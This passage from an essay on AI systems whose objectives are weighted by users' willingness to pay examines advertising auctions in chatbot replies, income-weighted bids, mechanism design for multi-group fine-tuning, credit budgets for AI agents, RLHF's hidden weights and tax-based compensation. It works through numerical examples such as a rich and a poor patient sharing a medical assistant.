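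Some of this improvement comes from how it was measured. A design that can leave advertisements out naturally produces replies that look more like replies without them, and the welfare measure counts ordinary content, which the earlier design couldn't choose. Revenue per advertisement also makes the new auction look more profitable than it is. Multiplying by the average number of advertisements gives about 3.5 per reply for the new auction and 3.4 for the earlier one. In the version that doesn't repeat advertisements, the figures are about 2.7 and 3.2, so it seems that a platform may have to give up some revenue to protect its answers.

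The minimum price makes irrelevant advertisements more expensive, but it doesn't ban them. NovaSkin could have entered the draw by bidding 3.5. The protection also depends on the value that the platform gives to ordinary content, and users don't choose that value. Han and Dai suggest that platforms could learn it from their own objectives and from users' behaviour.

If a platform based it on what each user would pay for an answer without advertisements, users' incomes would matter again. Suppose a poorer user dislikes irrelevant advertisements as much as a richer one but would pay only half as much to avoid them. The minimum bids for the poorer user's answers would halve, and both WanderBite and NovaSkin would become eligible. Han and Dai don't propose this, but it would be a natural step for anyone who wanted to measure total welfare entirely in money.

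### When bids are a fair measure

Adding up bids is easiest to defend when the bidders are companies. A dollar of profit is worth about a dollar to an airline or a hotel, as it was to the laundromat owners in Liscow's example. If two companies want the same space in a reply, the one that expects more profit from it usually bids more. Small companies that can't borrow are an exception, and Han and Dai leave advertisers' spending limits to future work.

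But a company's expected profit depends on how much its customers can pay. Suppose that a budget hostel and a luxury resort both want an assistant to recommend them to people planning a holiday. One in 20 people who click on the hostel's link books a stay, which earns the hostel $20, so a click is worth $1. One in 100 people who click on the resort's link books, but each booking earns the resort $600, so a click is worth $6. The resort can therefore bid six times as much for a click, even though the hostel suits five times as many of the people who click. The resort earns more per booking because its guests are rich enough to pay its prices. An auction that treats the two companies fairly may still serve rich travellers better than poor ones.

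Like any sum of WTP, bids from private individuals are least misleading when incomes are similar or preferences have little to do with income. Colleagues on similar salaries could reasonably bid over the settings of a shared scheduling assistant, and rich and poor users could bid over whether an assistant writes in lists or paragraphs. Bids are much more misleading when a system recommends housing, legal help or medical care, where rich and poor people may want different things.

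The people who read the answers, however, don't bid in the advertising auctions. Their interests count only through the reference model and τ in MOSAIC, or through the value of ordinary content in Han and Dai's design. The platform sets these and collects the advertisers' payments, so it may not choose what its users would.

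## Ways to correct an AI objective weighted by payment

A developer can stop an auction from favouring the rich by weighting the bids or by replacing money with credits distributed equally. Some people would instead limit bidding to commercial matters, or drop it and count each person equally. Defenders of unweighted bids would leave the auction unchanged and help the poor through taxes.

### Weighting the bids

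For small payments, multiplying each bid by the weight used in cost-benefit analysis, w_i = (y_ref / y_i)^η, cancels the advantage that a low λ gives the rich. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, define social welfare as the average of people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses, for example to help people on low incomes. They point out that giving everyone the same weight is also a value judgement. Equal weights favour the rich if the planner measures utility in dollars.

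Weights change who wins, so the payments must change too, or people will stop bidding honestly. Let v_i(x) be what person i would pay for outcome x. The system picks the outcome x* that maximises Σ w_i × v_i(x) and charges person i

p_i = (1/w_i) × [largest possible Σ w_j × v_j(x) − Σ w_j × v_j(x*)]

Both sums cover everyone except person i, so the bracket is the weighted loss that i's bid imposes on other people. Dividing by w_i converts it into i's own dollars. After paying, person i has gained

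v_i(x*) − p_i = (1/w_i) × [Σ w_k × v_k(x*) − a sum that i's bid can't affect]

where the sum over k includes person i. As long as w_i doesn't depend on the bid either, person i does best when the system maximises the weighted total of everyone's true values, and an honest bid makes it do so.

The table applies this to the two patients who disagree about a shared medical system, using η = 1 and a reference income of $60,000. It is an illustration, not a result from any of the papers on AI auctions.

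| | Income | Bid | Weight | Weighted bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich patient | $200,000 | $9,754 | 0.3 | $2,926 |
| Poor patient | $20,000 | $4,424 | 3 | $13,272 |

The system now uses the poor patient's setting, and the poor patient pays $2,926 divided by 3, or about $975. Without the division, someone on the same income who valued the setting at $2,000 would win with an honest bid and pay $2,926. That is $926 more than the setting was worth to them, so they would bid less.

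The scheme needs verified incomes. If the rich patient claimed to earn $20,000, their weighted bid would rise to $29,262 and they would win. They would also pay only $13,272 divided by 3, or $4,424, for something worth $9,754 to them, because a higher weight lowers the price. The developer can't solve this by treating high bidders as rich, because people would then bid less to get a higher weight. Even with tax records, a rich person could pay a poor one to bid on their behalf.

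Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, use a similar rule for a different kind of weight. They imagine several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, sharing the cost of fine-tuning one language model, which means training an existing model further. Each group reports its size and supplies a reward model, which scores answers by how much the group likes them. The developer then maximises

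Σ w_i × v_i − a penalty for moving away from the original model

where w_i is the group's size and v_i is the average score that its reward model gives to the new model's answers. Each group pays the loss it imposes on the rest of this objective. The payment isn't divided by w_i, because a group of seven people really does gain seven times as much as one member. A poor person with a weight of 3 does not gain three times as many dollars.

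This difference also explains why Sun and colleagues can rely on groups to report their own sizes. A group that exaggerates its size pays full price for the extra influence, whereas a person who exaggerates their poverty gets a discount.

The experiments used Llama 2 and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group could get more of what it wanted by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. When payments were added, honest reports gave the best result in every case tested.

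Calculating the payments exactly requires retraining the model without each group in turn, so 100 groups would need 100 extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer could reuse versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may mean paying some groups instead of charging them.

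They also rescale every group's scores, for example so that its favourite answer always scores 1. This stops a rich group from gaining influence by being willing to pay more for the answers it prefers. But rescaling hides differences in what is at stake, so a group choosing between treatments counts for no more per member than one choosing between jokes.

If bids are weighted by income, the choice of reference income can change the result of an auction like MOSAIC, which balances bids against a reference model. It can't change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The difference arises because MOSAIC's income weights apply to the bids but not to the reference model. With τ at $2,000, the chance that the system uses the poor patient's setting is about 0.85 if the reference income is $20,000 and over 0.99 if it is $60,000. The developer would therefore have to choose τ and the reference income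 together.

### Equal budgets of credits

Giving everyone the same budget avoids the need to know their incomes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests this for a world in which AI agents negotiate with each other for their users. Each user would receive the same amount of a special currency, and their agent would spend it on shared resources such as computing power, data and priority for urgent tasks.

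The idea comes from Ronald Dworkin, the critic of wealth maximisation. His standard of fairness, the envy test, requires that nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The test allows people to end up with very different things, provided the differences result from their preferences.

In one of the paper's examples, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in exchange for credits from the other, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. Bids in credits therefore still reflect which of a person's own wishes matter most to them. For a small change, a bid is roughly the gain in utility divided by the value of one more credit to that person. That value depends on what else they could do with the credit, not directly on how much money they have.

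Income can still matter indirectly. Suppose the two patients each have 100 credits to spend on two decisions about a shared assistant, one medical and one legal. They divide their credits in proportion to what they would gain. The poor patient would gain 0.25 from each decision and bids 50 credits on each. The rich patient would gain 0.05 from the medical decision but only 0.01 from the legal one, because they already have a lawyer. They bid 83 credits on the medical decision and win it, while the poor patient wins the legal one. The total gain is 0.30, compared with 0.50 if the poor patient had won both. Equal credits give people equal influence overall, even if one has much more at stake. Tomašev and colleagues call the welfare lost by meeting a fairness requirement the "price of fairness".

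The envy test also suits computing power better than a model's behaviour, because people can buy different amounts of computing power, but users of a shared model can't each have a different one.

Tomašev and colleagues consider letting people exchange agent currency for ordinary money, subject to rules that would protect its purpose. Those rules would have to be strict. If anyone can buy or sell a credit for $p, spending one costs everybody $p, and a bid in credits becomes roughly

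ΔU / (λ × p)

Letting people sell their credits brings back the payment-weighted objective. Suppose each patient receives 5,000 credits and a credit sells for $1, which in effect makes each patient $5,000 richer. Under logarithmic utility, the medical setting is now worth about $9,998 to the rich patient and $5,530 to the poor one, so the rich patient buys more credits and wins. The poor patient can sell their credits for $5,000, which adds about 0.22 to their utility, nearly as much as the setting would have. Sellable credits are a good way to give money to the poor, but they don't give the poor an equal say.

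Banning the sale of credits stops poor people from making an exchange they might want. The best argument for a ban is that each sale also harms people other than the seller. If 1,000 poor users want the same thing from a shared system, each one who sells their credits keeps the full price, while the loss of influence falls on all 1,000. They could all choose to sell and end up worse off. The same reasoning supports bans on selling votes.

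Even if nobody can sell credits, some people's agents will spend them better than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They also note that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them.

### Money for some decisions, votes for others

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes using money for only some decisions. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap, and he expects AI agents to make it very cheap. WTP would settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, while each person would have an equal vote on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood.

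Suppose a delivery company can send its trucks down a rich street or a poor one, and the fumes would lower every household's utility by 0.001 a year. Under logarithmic utility, a household on $200,000 would accept about $200 to put up with them, and a household on $20,000 would accept about $20. The company will use the poor street, but it pays the households there, so by their own valuation they are no worse off. The payment answers the objection that compensation goes unpaid.

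The households receive money only if they start with a right to clean air. If the company has the right to drive where it likes, the households have to pay to keep the trucks away, and the rich street can pay more. Krier accepts that "wealth influences willingness to pay" and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. He calls the initial assignment of rights a constitutional choice, and would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

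He also hopes that agents will help poor people bargain together. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's emissions. This would solve the problem of organising them but would not correct for λ. If each resident would accept $20, the coalition's price is $200,000. Ten thousand people with ten times the income would ask about $2 million for the same harm, so the factory would still choose the poorer place.

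Sorting decisions into these categories is also hard. Krier lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes. But when he imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, he has the developer's agent look for a price that every homeowner would accept. Another of his examples is a delivery route, which stops looking commercial when it runs past the home of a child with asthma.

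Equal votes remove the advantage of wealth, but they don't measure how much people care. Suppose that 60 residents would each gain 0.001 in utility if a bar closed later, and 40 would each lose 0.01 because of the noise. The later closing time wins the vote, although the total losses are more than six times the total gains.

Krier suggests taxing homeowners on whatever price they name, to stop them from demanding absurd prices. This could hurt poor owners who are honest. At a tax rate of 2 per cent, for example, someone who would not leave their home for less than $300,000 would owe $6,000 a year. That is 30 per cent of a $20,000 income but 3 per cent of a $200,000 income.

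Krier's main answer to inequality is to make sure everyone has an agent. Governments could provide basic agents, as they provide public defenders, or issue vouchers for agents, as Sweden does for schools. They could also give everyone a basic allowance of computing power. He would make support generous for healthcare choices and democratic decisions, but not for arguments about parking. These measures mostly pay for the agent, not for its bids. The rich patient would still outbid the poor one even if both had identical free agents. He also mentions giving people "agent wealth" to spend as they like, which would help with bidding if agents could use it to make offers.

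He expects the agents themselves to become cheap and similar, and compares them to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Companies already charge more for stronger models, and a rich user can run thousands of agents at once but can't use thousands of phones. In a negotiation, a better agent can also get a better deal by leaving the other side with a worse one. Even people with identical agents may get different results, because some people are better at using them.

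Sharp and colleagues don't think this outcome is inevitable, since falling costs could make a "good enough" agent available to almost everyone. They suggest studying "universal basic agency", a guaranteed minimum of AI assistance for every citizen, possibly with a legal duty for the agent to act only in its user's interest. This would protect poor people from being outwitted, but richer people could still outbid them.

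### Equal weight without payment

A developer could instead ignore money. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish AI systems that serve whoever operates them from systems that also take account of everyone they affect. As an ideal for the second kind, they describe social welfare functions, including the equally weighted sum of everyone's utility and the utility of the worst-off person alone. They note that if utility rises linearly with consumption (η = 0), the equally weighted sum is just total consumption, however unequally people share it.

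Korinek and Balwit don't think any society can agree on a complete ranking of outcomes. They would have AI systems follow the preferences people broadly share, such as saving lives, and leave the rest to politics. Their approach would rule out some abuses, but it wouldn't settle the choice between the two patients unless the public agreed on a rule for such cases.

Without bids, developers need another way to find out what people want. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model on their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns that adding up such choices may not measure welfare. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but still think on reflection that it shouldn't reproduce them.

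People's preferences also adapt to what they are used to. A tenant who has never been able to afford a lawyer might be delighted with a superficial answer about an eviction, while a richer tenant would complain. Ignoring money therefore doesn't remove every effect of poverty from the data. Tan and colleagues would rather train each system to meet standards that people have agreed on for its role. A medical system that followed the standards of a good doctor presumably wouldn't be influenced by which patient would pay more.

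RLHF already gives some people more weight than others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a simplified model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If the training questions resemble those users later ask, RLHF has the same average effect as randomly picking one of the people who compared the answers and following that person's choice. Each person's weight is their share of the comparisons. Payment can therefore affect people's weights through who is recruited to compare answers. If a company collected feedback only from paying subscribers, people who couldn't afford a subscription would have a weight of zero.

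A developer can make the weights equal by drawing one person at random, with the same chance for everybody, and having the system follow that person's choice. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, as long as the chances don't depend on what people report. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect, at least to a close approximation. For the two patients, the lottery is a coin toss, which does better than MOSAIC but worse than always using the poor patient's setting.

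Like a vote, the lottery doesn't account for how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all the possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The losses were limited in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and moral dilemmas about accidents.

They also propose maximising total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen minimum. This gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested the idea on the preferences of 2,387 people about language model answers. Maximising total utility, RLHF and the lottery all left some people worse off than choosing between answers at random would have. A minimum prevented this, but raising it reduced average welfare, mainly because satisfying the preferences of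 a small number of people made everyone else worse off.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence if the developer adds up utilities instead of running a lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate utilities with a common model in which people choose more consistently when they care more. So someone who compares answers carefully will seem to care more than someone who clicks carelessly, and will count for more in the total. Robbins's problem of comparing two people's satisfactions remains even when no money is involved.

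One advantage of payments is that they can discourage exaggeration. Sun and colleagues prove that if a developer maximises the total of reported scores without charging anyone, people can usually gain by exaggerating. A developer who gives up payments must therefore either accept some exaggeration or use a rule, such as the lottery, that ignores how strongly people feel.

### Leaving the correction to taxes

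If the winners of an auction compensate the losers, it may be better for the rich patient to win. Suppose the rich patient gets their setting and pays the poor patient $5,681, the least the poor patient would accept to go without theirs. The poor patient is then as well off as if they had won. The rich patient is better off than if they had lost, because the payment lowers their utility by about 0.03 and the setting raises it by 0.05. Weighting the bids would give the poor patient their setting instead, which would leave the rich patient worse off without making the poor patient better off.

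Auction revenue normally goes to the developer, who would have to pass it on. Korinek and Balwit similarly suggest that governments could tax harmful uses of AI and give the revenue to the people harmed. But promising the money to a losing bidder would undermine honest bidding. If the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, the rich patient would pay $4,424. A poor patient who expected to receive that payment could double it by doubling their bid. The developer could avoid this by giving the money to poor people who took no part in the auction, but then the poor patient would get nothing.

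Some auctions also raise too little money. In the earlier accuracy auction example, the rich users who won paid nothing, so there would be no revenue to share.

General taxation doesn't depend on the auction's revenue. If a government is willing to help the poor through income tax, the case for large weights on bids is much weaker. With Hendren's tax-based weights of about 1.15 for the poorest and 0.65 for the richest, the poor patient's bid would count as about $5,088 and the rich patient's as $6,340, so the rich patient would still win. With weights based on an η of 1, the poor patient would win easily. Which weights to use depends on whether the tax change would happen. Even if it did, it would help everyone on a low income rather than specifically people with the poor patient's illness.

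The tax defence is weakest when users live in different countries. If the rich patient lives in the United States and the poor patient lives in India, no income tax can move money from one to the other. Hendren's weights describe what one government can do within its borders, so they don't apply. Liscow would depart from the unweighted total only when a policy favours the rich and compensation is unlikely. A payment-weighted system shared by rich and poor countries meets both conditions. Neither Hendren nor Liscow applies the tax argument to such a system, but the conclusion follows from their reasoning.

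An international agreement to compensate the losers would be hard to reach. Korinek and Balwit observe that people agree on less as groups get larger, and that most laws are national. A developer could instead train a separate version for each country and let people bid only against others who live under the same tax system. This would stop rich countries from outbidding poor ones, but it would cost more and could make it easier to give poor countries a worse product. Sharp and colleagues warn that companies may one day sell weakened "export versions" of their agents.
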